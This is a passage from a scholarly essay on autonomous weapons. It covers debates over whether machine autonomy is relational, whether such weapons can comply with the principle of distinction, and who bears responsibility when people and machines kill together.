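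Suchman applies the idea to people too. Her briefing describes autonomy as a capacity that particular configurations of people and technologies make possible, whether we credit it to a human or a machine. A soldier on patrol can act independently because of training, a map, a radio and orders that leave some room for judgement. Others have reached similar views with different arguments. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, draws on bounded rationality, the idea that people reason with limited time and information. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, accepts that machines are not autonomous in the human sense but doubts whether humans fully are either. Suchman and Thimm (2024) deny, in the title of their article, that any machine acts outside relations with humans.

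The broad claim that a machine's autonomy is contingent is hard to dispute, but it applies equally to machines as simple as a kettle. It becomes informative when someone uses it to find out who arranged a particular machine's independence, and on what terms. Weber and Suchman also want to mark out human responsibility within such arrangements.

### Who decides how autonomous a robot is

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who study the ethics of technology, argue in *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014) that new technologies come out of negotiations among engineers, scientists, investors, regulators, journalists, politicians and the public. Designing a machine involves dividing tasks between it and the people around it. In a self-driving car, the designers assign steering and braking to the machine, but people still maintain the software and decide when and where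 to go.

The tasks that people hand over also determine what "autonomous" means in a given case. *Technology and Society's Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents (2017)*, a longer version of the argument, distinguishes several ways computer scientists use the word. Some mean only a high level of automation. Others mean that a robot navigates using an internal model of its surroundings, or simply that it responds to sensor input. None of these meanings implies free will or responsibility.

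One military example is a drone that can take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it without a pilot. People called it autonomous, which was true of its flying. But landing on a ship is very different from deciding whom to attack in a battle. Even in flight, the drone may be autonomous only under normal conditions, so an operator may still have to watch it and understand its status in case something irregular happens.

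Suppose the engineers can show that the drone lands safely in winds of up to thirty knots. The navy could accept that limit, pay for more trials, or keep an operator on duty in bad weather. Each decision would give the drone a different degree of independence, even if its software stayed the same. Noorman (2013), in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, adds that such negotiations settle what a technology means and how people assign responsibility for it.

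People who make and sell weapons also take part in the negotiation. Geographical Imaginations reports that at a 2014 trade fair in Tel Aviv, Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries described a loitering munition as a drone "that thinks and decides for itself" and added that it could surprise an operator who was not clear about its logic. Johnson and Noorman recommend that anyone who claims a machine decides for itself should specify what they mean, because developers have an incentive to exaggerate. A buyer would want to know which decisions Jona meant, and would have even more reason to ask how the drone could surprise its operator.

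Johnson and Noorman are less radical than Weber and Suchman. They treat people and artefacts as separate components and ask who assigned which tasks to each. Weber and Suchman also ask why people drew the line between human and machine where they did. Johnson and Noorman's simpler approach already provides much of what an inquiry into a killing needs, because it produces a list of decisions and the people who made them.

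### Suchman's argument from the principle of distinction

Nothing so far shows that an autonomous weapon would break the law. For that, Suchman's briefing relies on a further argument about what machines can do. She confines it to weapons that select human targets, including vehicles and buildings with people in them, and leaves aside defences against missiles and other unmanned devices. Her argument has roughly these steps:

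1. An attack on people is lawful only if the attacker distinguishes combatants from civilians, and from soldiers who are surrendering or wounded.
2. No such rule can spell out every situation it covers, so whoever follows it must judge whether the present situation fits.
3. A machine can follow a rule only if its designers have specified, without ambiguity, the conditions for each action.
4. "Civilian" has no definition that designers could turn into such a specification.
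5. Therefore a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself cannot comply with the law, and states should prohibit it.

The second premise comes from Suchman's earlier research on how people use plans. An order to hold fire unless threatened is vague, but it works because soldiers can usually recognise a threat when they meet one. Listing every kind of threat would be impossible, and trying to would make the order less useful. Soldiers rely instead on what armed forces call situational awareness, an understanding of their surroundings that includes politics and culture as well as the positions of troops. Suchman thinks the law of war presupposes this ability and cannot fully describe it.

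For the fourth premise, she points out that Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and that the Geneva Conventions of 1949 leave much to common sense. A camera may detect a human being, but many fighters wear no uniform, and matching faces or behaviour against stored profiles produces false alarms. The legal category is also unsettled. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law (2026)* finds that the test for whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities fails when the civilian sets up a group of autonomous software agents that then carry out a cyber operation. To apply the test, lawyers would need some measure of how much of the operation the civilian had fixed in advance. Programmers cannot encode the answer if lawyers cannot yet say who counts as a participant in such cases.

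Suchman states her conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In her numbered summary she expresses "serious doubts" about whether lawful autonomous weapons are feasible, but she ends by saying that nobody can encode the necessary abilities and that the weapons violate the law. She also says her argument rests on empirical evidence, not on principle. A lack of progress by 2016 would justify the doubts, but to reach the stronger conclusion she needs the third premise, a general claim about how machines work.

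### Correct software and reliable software

Suchman supports her case with a distinction between correct and reliable software. The computer scientist David Parnas drew it in the 1980s while criticising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Software is correct if it does what its specification requires, which engineers can check. It is reliable only if it also copes with the conditions it meets in operation, including any that the specification's writers did not foresee.

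The software in the farm example could have been correct. Its specification required it to display any vehicle that scored above 80, and it displayed the truck, which scored 87. The fault was in assuming that a high score meant a rocket launcher in a district where farmers moved irrigation pipes. A simulated test would have exposed that fault only if someone had thought to include pipes.

Suchman concludes that developers can establish reliability only through repeated trials in realistic conditions or through actual use, and that neither is possible for complex, deadly weapons. This was true of the missile shield, which would have had to work the first time in a nuclear war. It is less true of a small drone that an army uses thousands of times in a long war, because its makers can study the failures and change the software between flights. But early versions will hit people by mistake while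 the makers are still learning. Their findings may also be poor, because someone has to go to the site to find out who died, and an army may be unable or unwilling to do this. Opponents will also change their behaviour. Suchman points out that combatants work hard to defeat assumptions about what they will do, which makes war different from the settings where automation has succeeded.

### Learning without written rules

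The third premise best fits software whose rules programmers write by hand. Nobody can write down the exact conditions under which a picture shows a dog, but a machine-learning program trained on thousands of labelled pictures can recognise dogs it has never seen. Such a program would not need an explicit definition of a civilian either.

Suchman answers in a footnote that learning programs still depend on data in formats that someone has specified, and lack the open-ended input that people have. This fairly described most image classifiers in 2016, which sorted pictures into a fixed list of categories. Current models take in pictures, speech and text together, and can answer questions about scenes that nobody listed in advance. Her statement that there was no evidence of progress towards situational awareness is out of date, and the third premise fails as a general claim about machines.

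The fourth premise is more convincing, but for a different reason. A program learns from examples for which someone knows the right answer. A photograph usually shows whether an animal is a dog, but it often doesn't show whether a person is a civilian. A man on a roof with a telephone may be calling his sister or directing mortar fire, and a photograph of him could look the same in either case. More training would not help a program find information that the photograph lacks.

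However, a soldier looking at the same picture would do no better. The soldier's advantage is being able to ask a neighbour, wait for the man to do something, or use local knowledge that nobody put into the program. Engineers could build some of this into a weapon, for example by making it hold its fire and call for help when the evidence is weak. Whether they do so, and whether a commander allows the time, depends on the configuration as well as the machine's intelligence.

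A classifier also typically produces a score, whereas the law requires a yes-or-no answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War (2025)* quotes the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* on objects with both civilian and military uses, which "are either military objectives or they are not". Someone therefore has to decide what score is high enough to attack. A lower threshold will let fewer launchers escape but kill more farmers, and no amount of labelled pictures can determine which trade-off is acceptable.

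*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* proposes a way to test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, respect distinction in simulated conflicts. The test counts how often a model attacks plainly civilian targets and how often it chooses dual-use ones. This is useful for judging software that advises commanders, but a model's refusal to bomb a school that the scenario calls a school does not show whether a drone could recognise one through smoke. For weapons that select people as targets, the most relevant evidence would be error rates in the places where armies mean to use them, which a simulation cannot supply.

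### The case against a blanket ban

*Warfare (2026)* states the usual objection to autonomous weapons, that nobody could lawfully use one unless it understood context and could tell combatants from civilians. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that the law places this duty on the people who attack, not on their equipment. Neither a rifle nor a bomb can tell combatants from civilians, so soldiers have to use them where the results will be lawful. The same holds for autonomous weapons, so the principle of distinction rules out particular uses of existing and near-future systems but does not support a blanket ban.

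Much of Wood's evidence concerns weapons that attack equipment. A missile that homes in on radar signals, or a gun that shoots down other missiles, needs only to recognise the signature of a military object. An anti-tank weapon may mistake a bulldozer or a tractor for a tank. Wood sees this as a reason not to use it near building sites or farms unless the military advantage is great and no weapon less likely to make this mistake is available.

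Human targets are harder, but Wood thinks critics exaggerate what the law demands. The law protects enemies who clearly express an intention to surrender, so a weapon does not have to guess whether others secretly want to. Machines can recognise the pattern of raised hands and a dropped rifle, and Wood reports that some existing platforms already do. Machines can also match uniforms about as well as a soldier can. When enemies are wounded, the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot who cannot see that an enemy on the ground is unconscious does not face the same standard as a soldier standing in the trench, and Wood would treat a distant drone like the pilot.

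Wood concedes that in wars where fighters wear no uniform, an autonomous weapon could hardly tell them from civilians when nobody is fighting. But human soldiers cannot do this either, and the law requires them to treat people as civilians until those people take part in the violence. A weapon could follow the same policy by firing only at someone who is using a gun against protected people or friendly troops. It would not target lookouts or people who lay bombs, which would make it less effective but not unlawful.

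These are substantial answers to Suchman, but Wood gives no error rates from combat, so they do not show how well the machines work in battle. A weapon that recognises surrender on a test range may not recognise it when a soldier crawls out of a collapsed bunker with one arm raised.

Wood imagines an attack on an enemy command centre in a city. The building holds mostly soldiers, along with five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries, and Wood stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which will kill everyone inside and may damage the office building next door, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises uniforms reliably and weapons less reliably. It will probably shoot three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol.

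Wood argues that only people can attack, in reply to a possible objection that the drone aims at civilians while the bomb kills them as a side effect. The drone executes a process, as an artillery shell follows its path, and the person who releases the drone directs it at the command centre in both the legal and the ordinary sense. Since the drone will kill fewer civilians, the rule on precautions would make it unlawful to choose the bomb, so on this reasoning using an autonomous weapon is sometimes obligatory.

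A ban based on distinction alone looks odd in this comparison, because it would forbid the drone and allow the bomb. But this result depends on counting the whole operation as a single attack on a building. If each shot counts separately, the drone's software has picked out a cleaner as a target, and an investigator would ask whether the person who released the drone had done everything feasible to verify whom it would shoot. The ICRC is closer to this second way of counting, since it wants commanders to be satisfied in advance that every strike will be lawful. Wood also stipulates that the attacker knows the drone's error rate. In practice, that rate would come from tests, and Parnas's distinction applies to it. Wood accepts that less predictable weapons will have fewer lawful uses.

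### Two separate claims

Suchman and Wood disagree about whether to ban autonomous weapons, but both deny that a machine bears legal duties, and both judge a weapon by the circumstances of its use as well as its mechanism. If Wood's drone is lawful, it is because someone sent it into a particular building with a known number of civilians. The claim that autonomy depends on a configuration therefore does not by itself favour a ban. Suchman's case for a ban also relies on the claim that machines cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

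Different things would count against the two claims, although people often treat them as one. The second claim is empirical: it is already false for some military equipment and doubtful for soldiers in uniform, but it remains strong for people whose status depends on what they are doing and why. If an army had a weapon that made fewer mistakes about people than trained soldiers did, Suchman's argument from distinction would lose most of its force against that weapon.

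The claim that autonomy is relational would hold even for a weapon that recognised civilians well, because its success would still depend on the people who chose the training examples, set the threshold, updated the software and decided where to send it. It might fail badly in a country where farmers carry rifles, even with the same circuits. But the failures of today's machines do not prove that autonomy is relational, since a machine with fixed inner powers could also be bad at recognising civilians.

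One part of Suchman's case would hold even if machines had perfect recognition. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* calls it technically false to speak of machines applying legal rules, and quotes the international lawyer Marco Sassòli as saying that the law of war addresses only human beings. If a weapon sorted people exactly as a good lawyer would, the duty to distinguish would still belong to the people who used it. Opponents who want to forbid even that weapon need a different reason, such as the value of having a person deliberate before a killing.

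### What definitions and scales are for

If a machine's autonomy depends on its configuration, defining autonomous weapons may seem pointless. *Meaningful Human Command (2026)* notes that there is still no universally accepted definition or benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. The most common definitions, including the Pentagon's, are functional, meaning that they identify a weapon by what it can do once someone has activated it.

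A functional definition suits a treaty or a military regulation because officials can apply it without settling what agency is. Suchman adopts one in her briefing and tells the diplomats that they can define autonomy objectively, provided they agree on the criteria. But such definitions are broad. As Wood observes, the usual one covers the automatic guns that navies have used against missiles for decades, so a ban on everything it covers would go much further than most campaigners want. A negotiator may need a narrower definition than an engineer does, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems (2026)* offers a framework for fitting definitions to their purposes.

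Engineers often prefer to rate autonomy on a scale. *Meaningful Human Command* reports general agreement that autonomy is a spectrum, based on how far a system can control its own movement and functions such as sensing, identifying and attacking a target. Grading each function separately helps a navy decide how many operators to train or which version of a drone to buy. But a single overall grade can mislead. The carrier drone would score highly because it flies itself, while a landmine would score near the bottom because it cannot move and has no computer, even though nobody approves each attack.

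Suchman accepts that there are degrees of automation but insists that autonomy begins at a definite point. She counts a system as autonomous, however simple or sophisticated it is, once its design no longer requires human control over selecting and attacking targets. She would identify that point by whether someone can still make a deliberate judgement about the lawfulness of a target, which raises the disputed question of how much human control is enough.

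The relational view would make a poor legal definition, because every machine depends on people. It is more useful to designers, who can ask how much time and information an operator has in a given arrangement, and to investigators after something goes wrong. It also lets them look beyond the battlefield, as Suchman does in her chapter on democratic governance in the 2025 book that Bächle and Bareis introduce.

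Applying a functional definition can require the same kind of investigation. Suchman cites Gubrud's point that whether an object is a target depends on the weapon or the people controlling it, not on the object itself. In the test off California, the crew might have specified one particular freighter, in which case a person selected the target, or any ship of a certain shape, in which case the software did. If they specified the largest vessel in an area, lawyers could argue about who or what selected it. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's directive on such weapons, thought it valid to ask whether the missile counted as autonomous. Outsiders could not answer, because the instructions people had given it were secret.

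## If agency is shared, why should only people answer for killing?

If people and machines carry out a killing together, we need an argument for why only the people should answer for it, even though nobody proposes to put the machines on trial. Philosophers have mostly come to this question from a different worry, that once a machine acts independently enough, nobody can fairly answer for what it does. They call this a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for being blamed.

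### Machines that learn from experience

The name "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004). *The responsibility gap* starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts, be free to decide and have alternatives to choose from. Under this principle, someone is usually responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do and, in effect, transfers control to the user through the operating manual. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

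Matthias then imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmers can say that their method was sound and the vehicle relied on data it had gathered on Mars. In another of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Some of these systems learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are part of how they work and do not prove that they were badly made.

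Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and he thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic. He concedes that the maker of a lift that learns from its errors might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. His critics consider it close to the main point, because the maker can foresee that such a lift will strand somebody, even if it cannot foresee which executive will miss a meeting.

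### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into a case against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine makes no mistake about them. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so whom should a court try? His argument runs roughly as follows:

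1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The designers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot fairly answer for what it chooses to do.
3. The officer who sends it into battle cannot fairly answer for its choices either.
4. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

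If the designers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices its designers neither wanted nor predicted. Sparrow compares blaming the designers for those choices with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armies would prefer to blame the commanding officer, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. But if a machine really chose its own targets, the officer's orders would influence its choices without determining them, and the officer might go to prison for a decision somebody or something else had made.

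Sparrow thinks a machine can be punished only if it can suffer, in a way that would leave us feeling we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Switching off a computer does not make it suffer like that. A robot that could would count as a moral person, and an army that sent it to war to spare human soldiers would only be risking different soldiers. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons that cannot suffer in this way with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to answer for what they do.

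Keeping a person in charge of each decision to fire would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to abandon the practice because battles are speeding up and enemies can jam the radio link. He also does not think human approval fully solves the problem. A fighter pilot may rely on a display where software turns radar signals into icons for friends and enemies. If an icon is wrong, the pilot has based the decision on a mistaken judgement made by someone or something else. The operator who saw a score of 87 beside a farm truck was in the same position.

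### Arming what you cannot control

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply by examining the comparison with children more closely. They agree that children can do terrible things for which nobody is fully responsible. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993, their parents presumably could not have foreseen it. Child soldiers are different because adults armed them. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and led them into actions where unjust killings were likely, so Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for those killings. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone without the skill or moral judgement for it is negligent, like a person who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home. The same holds for anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot.

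This reply works best against bad weapons. If a weapon harmed fewer civilians than soldiers would, sending it might be the careful choice, and it would be hard to call the commander negligent. For such cases, Simpson and Müller borrow an idea from engineering. A system's "tolerance level" is how reliable it ought to be, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk of failure. If a bridge rated for five tons collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the official who inspected the work is too. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps away a well-built bridge, nobody is to blame.

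They say an army may use robots in a fighting force only if the risk that a civilian dies unjustly is lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as the technology allows. Public authorities have to set and enforce this standard, engineers have to build to it, and commanders have to stay within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. But a weapon that met both conditions might still attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and then nobody would be to blame.

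So Simpson and Müller shrink the gap without removing it. They make the remaining gap less troubling by separating responsibility from blame. A company that sells a useful malaria drug, knowing that it makes a few patients hallucinate, may owe those patients compensation even though selling the drug was not wrong. An army could owe a bereaved family payment and an explanation on the same grounds. Sparrow might answer that the family asked why someone killed their relatives and would learn only about an acceptable rate of error. The strike on the farm is an easier case because the software was meant for use among farms but was trained on few pictures of farm equipment, so it was less reliable than it could have been.

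### One missing agent or too many people?

Sparrow's argument relies on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. On this principle, people cannot be responsible for what an autonomous machine does. But the principle is doubtful even for human agents, since someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer freely chose to commit it.

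The principle looks even weaker if a weapon's autonomy depends on human choices. A weapon can choose among targets because people gave it an area to search, a threshold for firing and no radio link. Since they arranged its independence, it is odd to cite that independence as the reason they are not responsible. An investigator who finds no single, isolated agent behind a killing may have been wrong to look for one.

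However, Matthias's argument does not depend on the machine being an isolated agent. It concerns control and knowledge, and people and machines acting together can produce a result that nobody involved foresaw. Describing the machine's autonomy as relational does not give those people the knowledge they lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible when it fails.

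Nyholm narrows this version of the gap. Someone who uses a dangerous device that runs on random numbers cannot predict what it will do, but they are plainly responsible if it hurts someone, because they chose to use it. Unpredictability alone is therefore no excuse. It matters more whether people should have expected harm of that general kind. A commander may not know which truck the software will mistake for a launcher, but still know that it will mistake some. A true gap would arise only if a weapon that people had good reason to trust caused a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected. That could happen, but it is much rarer than a machine doing something its makers did not predict.

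In most cases the difficulty is what scholars of government call the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a harm that it is hard or impossible to say what each should answer for. In the farm example, the engineers may have expected the operator to catch the software's mistakes, the commander may have trusted the supplier's tests, and the operator may have assumed that a high score already ruled out farm vehicles. Each relied on a check that someone else was supposed to make. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, warn of the same problem in healthcare, where therapists, technicians and families can each assume that others, or an institution, will take responsibility.

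Often this leaves too many responsible people rather than too few, and the difficulty is working out each person's share. But sometimes everyone acts reasonably, given what they know, and the harm happens anyway. That leaves a responsibility gap that no autonomous machine created. Contingent autonomy therefore removes the main support for Sparrow's gap, but leaves a problem that armies, hospitals and ministries had long before they had computers. This is some progress, because an organisation can act on that problem in advance. The brigade could have made one named officer responsible for finding out what might be mistaken for a launcher in that district. But this does not explain why only people should be accountable.

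### Why the machine's share falls on nobody

In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) approaches that question from international relations. She calls something a moral agent if it can deliberate, reflect on its reasons and the likely results of its actions, and act accordingly. It makes sense to assign duties or blame only to such agents. Machines at present lack what she calls reflexive autonomy, the capacity to examine and change the plans they act on, for reasons of their own. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that can find, track and fire at targets by itself, is autonomous only in a much weaker sense.

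Nyholm makes a similar distinction by ranking kinds of agency. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket pursues a goal. A self-driving car also follows rules while pursuing its goal, and it gives way to a supervisor who can stop it. Responsible agents can also understand criticism of their actions and respond by defending them or changing course. Nyholm wrote in 2017 that a car could not take part in such a discussion.

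A chatbot can now produce reasons for and against an attack and concede a point under criticism, so the ability to talk about reasons no longer separates people from machines. But an officer who admits to an unjustified killing has a career and a conscience at stake and owes something to the survivors, whereas a program that prints the same admission takes on no obligation to anyone. A program also doesn't meet Erskine's condition by rewriting its own code because an engineer told it to, though she leaves open whether some future machine could meet it.

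Sparrow relies on suffering instead, but people regularly hold states and companies responsible even though neither can suffer. Erskine thinks they are right to, because a formal organisation can deliberate and review its conduct without being conscious. If responsibility requires feeling, it is a mistake to blame an army as a body, and if it does not, a lack of feeling cannot be what rules out machines. The best reply is that organisations are made partly of people. Sanctions on a state harm people in it, sometimes unfairly, and its officials can feel ashamed and change its policies, whereas dismantling a robot affects nobody in that way.

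People easily forget that a machine cannot be held responsible. Erskine recounts the test of a mine-clearing robot, shaped like a stick insect, that lost a leg each time it set off a mine. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane. If soldiers can credit such a simple device with pain, they can also credit a targeting system with responsibility. Erskine calls this misplaced responsibility. It occurs when people hand their duties over to a machine, and also when they think their own share has shrunk because a machine carries part of it. If ten people and a computer contribute to a wrongful death, the computer cannot take an eleventh of the responsibility, because nobody would answer for that part.

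### Choosing among the people

Nyholm thinks it should not be in doubt that some people are responsible for what military robots do, and that the question should be which people bear the most responsibility. He treats the robot as a junior partner in a collaboration, like a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we blame the adult for planning and supervising the robbery. To find the equivalent of the adult, he would ask who supervises the robot, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works.

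In the farm case, these questions lead to different people. The operator could have stopped the strike, the software followed the commander's preference for speed, and the supplier understood how it worked. Nyholm does not rank his questions, and he admits that they will often be hard to answer.

Supervision can also be mostly nominal. In May 2016 a man died when his Tesla, driving on autopilot, hit a truck that its sensors had not detected. Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Google had accepted some responsibility three months earlier, when one of its test cars hit a bus. Nyholm thinks both positions can make sense, since Tesla left supervision to the driver while Google's engineers supervised its cars themselves. But the companies had designed these arrangements, and Tesla's put the responsibility on its customer. Nyholm also accepts that there could be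 a real gap in responsibility if people lost control of a robot altogether.

An army can settle much of the question of who answers for a killing before anyone fires. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and restricts what each may do. If armies use autonomous weapons within that chain, responsibility for the weapons' actions falls on their creators and on civilian and military superiors. Himmelreich bases the commander's responsibility on control, and limits the claim to commanders who had a real choice about whether to use a risky weapon. DKI APCSS adds that commanders must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, so they should not use one they cannot reliably understand in the place where they mean to use it. If they do, the chain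 of command that authorised it is culpable, and the system's records may supply the evidence.

In a chain of command, people know beforehand what they will have to answer for. But in the farm example, several of the people who mattered were outside the chain. No officer commanded the contract workers who sorted the pictures or the executives who sold the system.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose a bolder solution, "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing would agree in advance to answer for whatever the robots did, even without any causal connection to it, in return for the prestige of the office. Santoni de Sio (2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability. The proposal could help close only the second kind. A minister who had signed would have to face the farming family, explain and perhaps resign. Signing would not make the minister culpable for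 pipes being mistaken for launch tubes, but it would give the minister a strong reason to ask about farm equipment before the system went into service.

### When the organisation answers

Some decisions belong to a group more than to any of its members. Suppose three officials must decide whether the army should accept the targeting software. They agree to accept it only if it is accurate enough, the operators are trained well enough, and the army needs it now. Each official thinks just one condition is unmet, and each picks a different one. They vote on the conditions one at a time, and each passes by two votes to one, so the group accepts software that each member would have rejected.

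Some philosophers conclude that the board as a whole is responsible in cases like this. According to Erskine, a group can bear responsibility if it has an identity beyond that of its members, lasts over time, regards itself as a unit, and has procedures for making, reviewing and carrying out decisions. Most states meet these conditions, but a loose coalition formed for one war does not, so the separate governments remain responsible for its acts. A machine can help a military unit make decisions without having to answer for them, because the unit is responsible for them.

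Collective responsibility suits the problem of many hands because the remedies are often collective. An army can compensate the family, lengthen the time limit and reject software that nobody has tested on farms, none of which the operator could do. Critics object that collective responsibility lets guilty individuals escape blame and places it on innocent members. Its defenders can limit it to those who took part in the decision or could have prevented it, and they can also hold individuals to account. Each of the three officials could fairly be asked why they used a procedure in which they never gave their overall verdict.

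### Answering for where the line falls

Weber and Suchman demand that human responsibility be marked out, and they include people whom the other approaches tend to miss. They see responsibility, like autonomy, as existing within a particular arrangement of people and machines, so the people who design the arrangement bear some responsibility even if they never approve a strike. On the farm, somebody divided the work between the machine and the operator by deciding that the software would choose which trucks to examine and that a person would have forty seconds to choose between two options.

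Kropp and Renner apply similar ideas to a boy they call Noah, who washes his hands compulsively. He can join a trial of a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and gently signals him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy. It is hard to say who is acting automatically here, because Noah's washing has become almost mechanical and the wristband may adjust its own thresholds as it collects data. Kropp and Renner call this co-agency, and they argue that no single member of such a network can take on the whole responsibility. But they also observe that none of the actors who authorise the introduction of AI is itself an AI. They see the organisation's choice to bring the system in as the decisive moment.

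They support this partly by saying that technology cannot change itself, which is less true now that AI systems write and alter software. The point about authorisation does not depend on that claim, because somebody has to let a system make such changes. War also differs from therapy in whether people consent to the risk. Noah was eager to try the wristband and his family could refuse it, but nobody asked the farming family whether they accepted the risk from the brigade's software. The people who authorised that software therefore have more to justify.

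### Can people draw the line to excuse themselves?

If people make the boundary between human and machine rather than discover it, the powerful may draw it to suit themselves. A supplier could call the strike on the farm an operator error, and an army could call it a software fault. At the trade fair in Tel Aviv, according to Geographical Imaginations, Itzhar Jona also praised his company's loitering munition for sparing its operator from flying it back and from the dilemmas that might come up. Someone had drawn the boundary in advance so that handling those dilemmas was no longer anyone's job. A scholar who thinks no true boundary ever existed seems to have little basis for objecting.

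One answer is that a company can try to avoid blame just as easily when people believe the boundary between humans and machines is natural. It can say that its machine is autonomous and that nobody could have controlled it. If people made the boundary, an investigator can at least ask who made it and what they gained.

A better answer is that a line people draw need not be arbitrary. Legislators choose the age of adulthood, and biology does not fix it at eighteen, but a law that set it at six would be bad because of what six-year-olds are like. Whoever decides who should answer for a killing also faces facts they did not choose, such as who had read the warning, who could have lengthened the time limit, and whether blame could mean anything to the thing being blamed. Weber and Suchman model their approach on feminist work that dismantles supposedly natural distinctions while recognising their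 historical effects. The distinction between persons and things has such effects because people have built courts, punishments and duties to the bereaved around it.

This is enough to defeat the charge that anything goes, and it rules out blaming today's machines. It does not show that anyone has to answer for a killing at all. Showing that requires a moral premise like Sparrow's, that we owe it to the people we kill in war to take responsibility for their deaths. Weber and Suchman take such a premise from the law and ethics of war. They could not have derived it from the claim that people and machines are inseparable, because that claim is about how things happen.

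The answer also gives little guidance on how to divide accountability among the people involved. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) suggests a useful test, which is to ask, before arguing over whether a technology is autonomous, whether using it will make anyone in the organisation more or less accountable. A munition that spares its operator all dilemmas would probably do badly. But an army could do well by court-martialling more operators, so the test needs a further condition that people answer only for what they could have known and changed. Under that condition, the commander would answer for the forty seconds, the procurement officials for accepting tests that included hardly any farm equipment, and the executives for any warning they kept to themselves. The operator would answer only for what a careful person could have seen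 in one still image.

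## Who gets blamed when people and machines fail together?

Commanders, courts, official investigators and newspapers decide who takes the blame for a killing, and they do not always choose the people who could have prevented it. After accidents in nuclear power and civil aviation, the people at the controls have often taken the blame. Two American attacks on civilians, over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and in Afghanistan in 2010, only partly fit that pattern.

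### Responsibility practices

Johnson and Noorman, in Technology and Society, use "responsibility practices" to mean a community's established ways of understanding, judging and distributing responsibility. For example, a new engineer learns what the job involves from manuals, codes of ethics and colleagues. Taking the job counts as accepting its duties, and an engineer who neglects them may get a quiet word from a colleague or a bad appraisal. Some practices are disputed, as when a search engine returns pornography for an innocent query and some people blame the person who typed it while others blame the designers or the owners of the website.

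New technology unsettles these practices because it changes who does what. People then negotiate over what the technology should do and who is responsible for it. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, Noorman examines such negotiations within the US armed forces after they adopted drones. Drone pilots had to learn new skills, commanders had to develop new strategies, and the way they reached decisions changed. The services therefore had to work out again who was responsible for what, while journalists and the public argued about the ethics of drone warfare.

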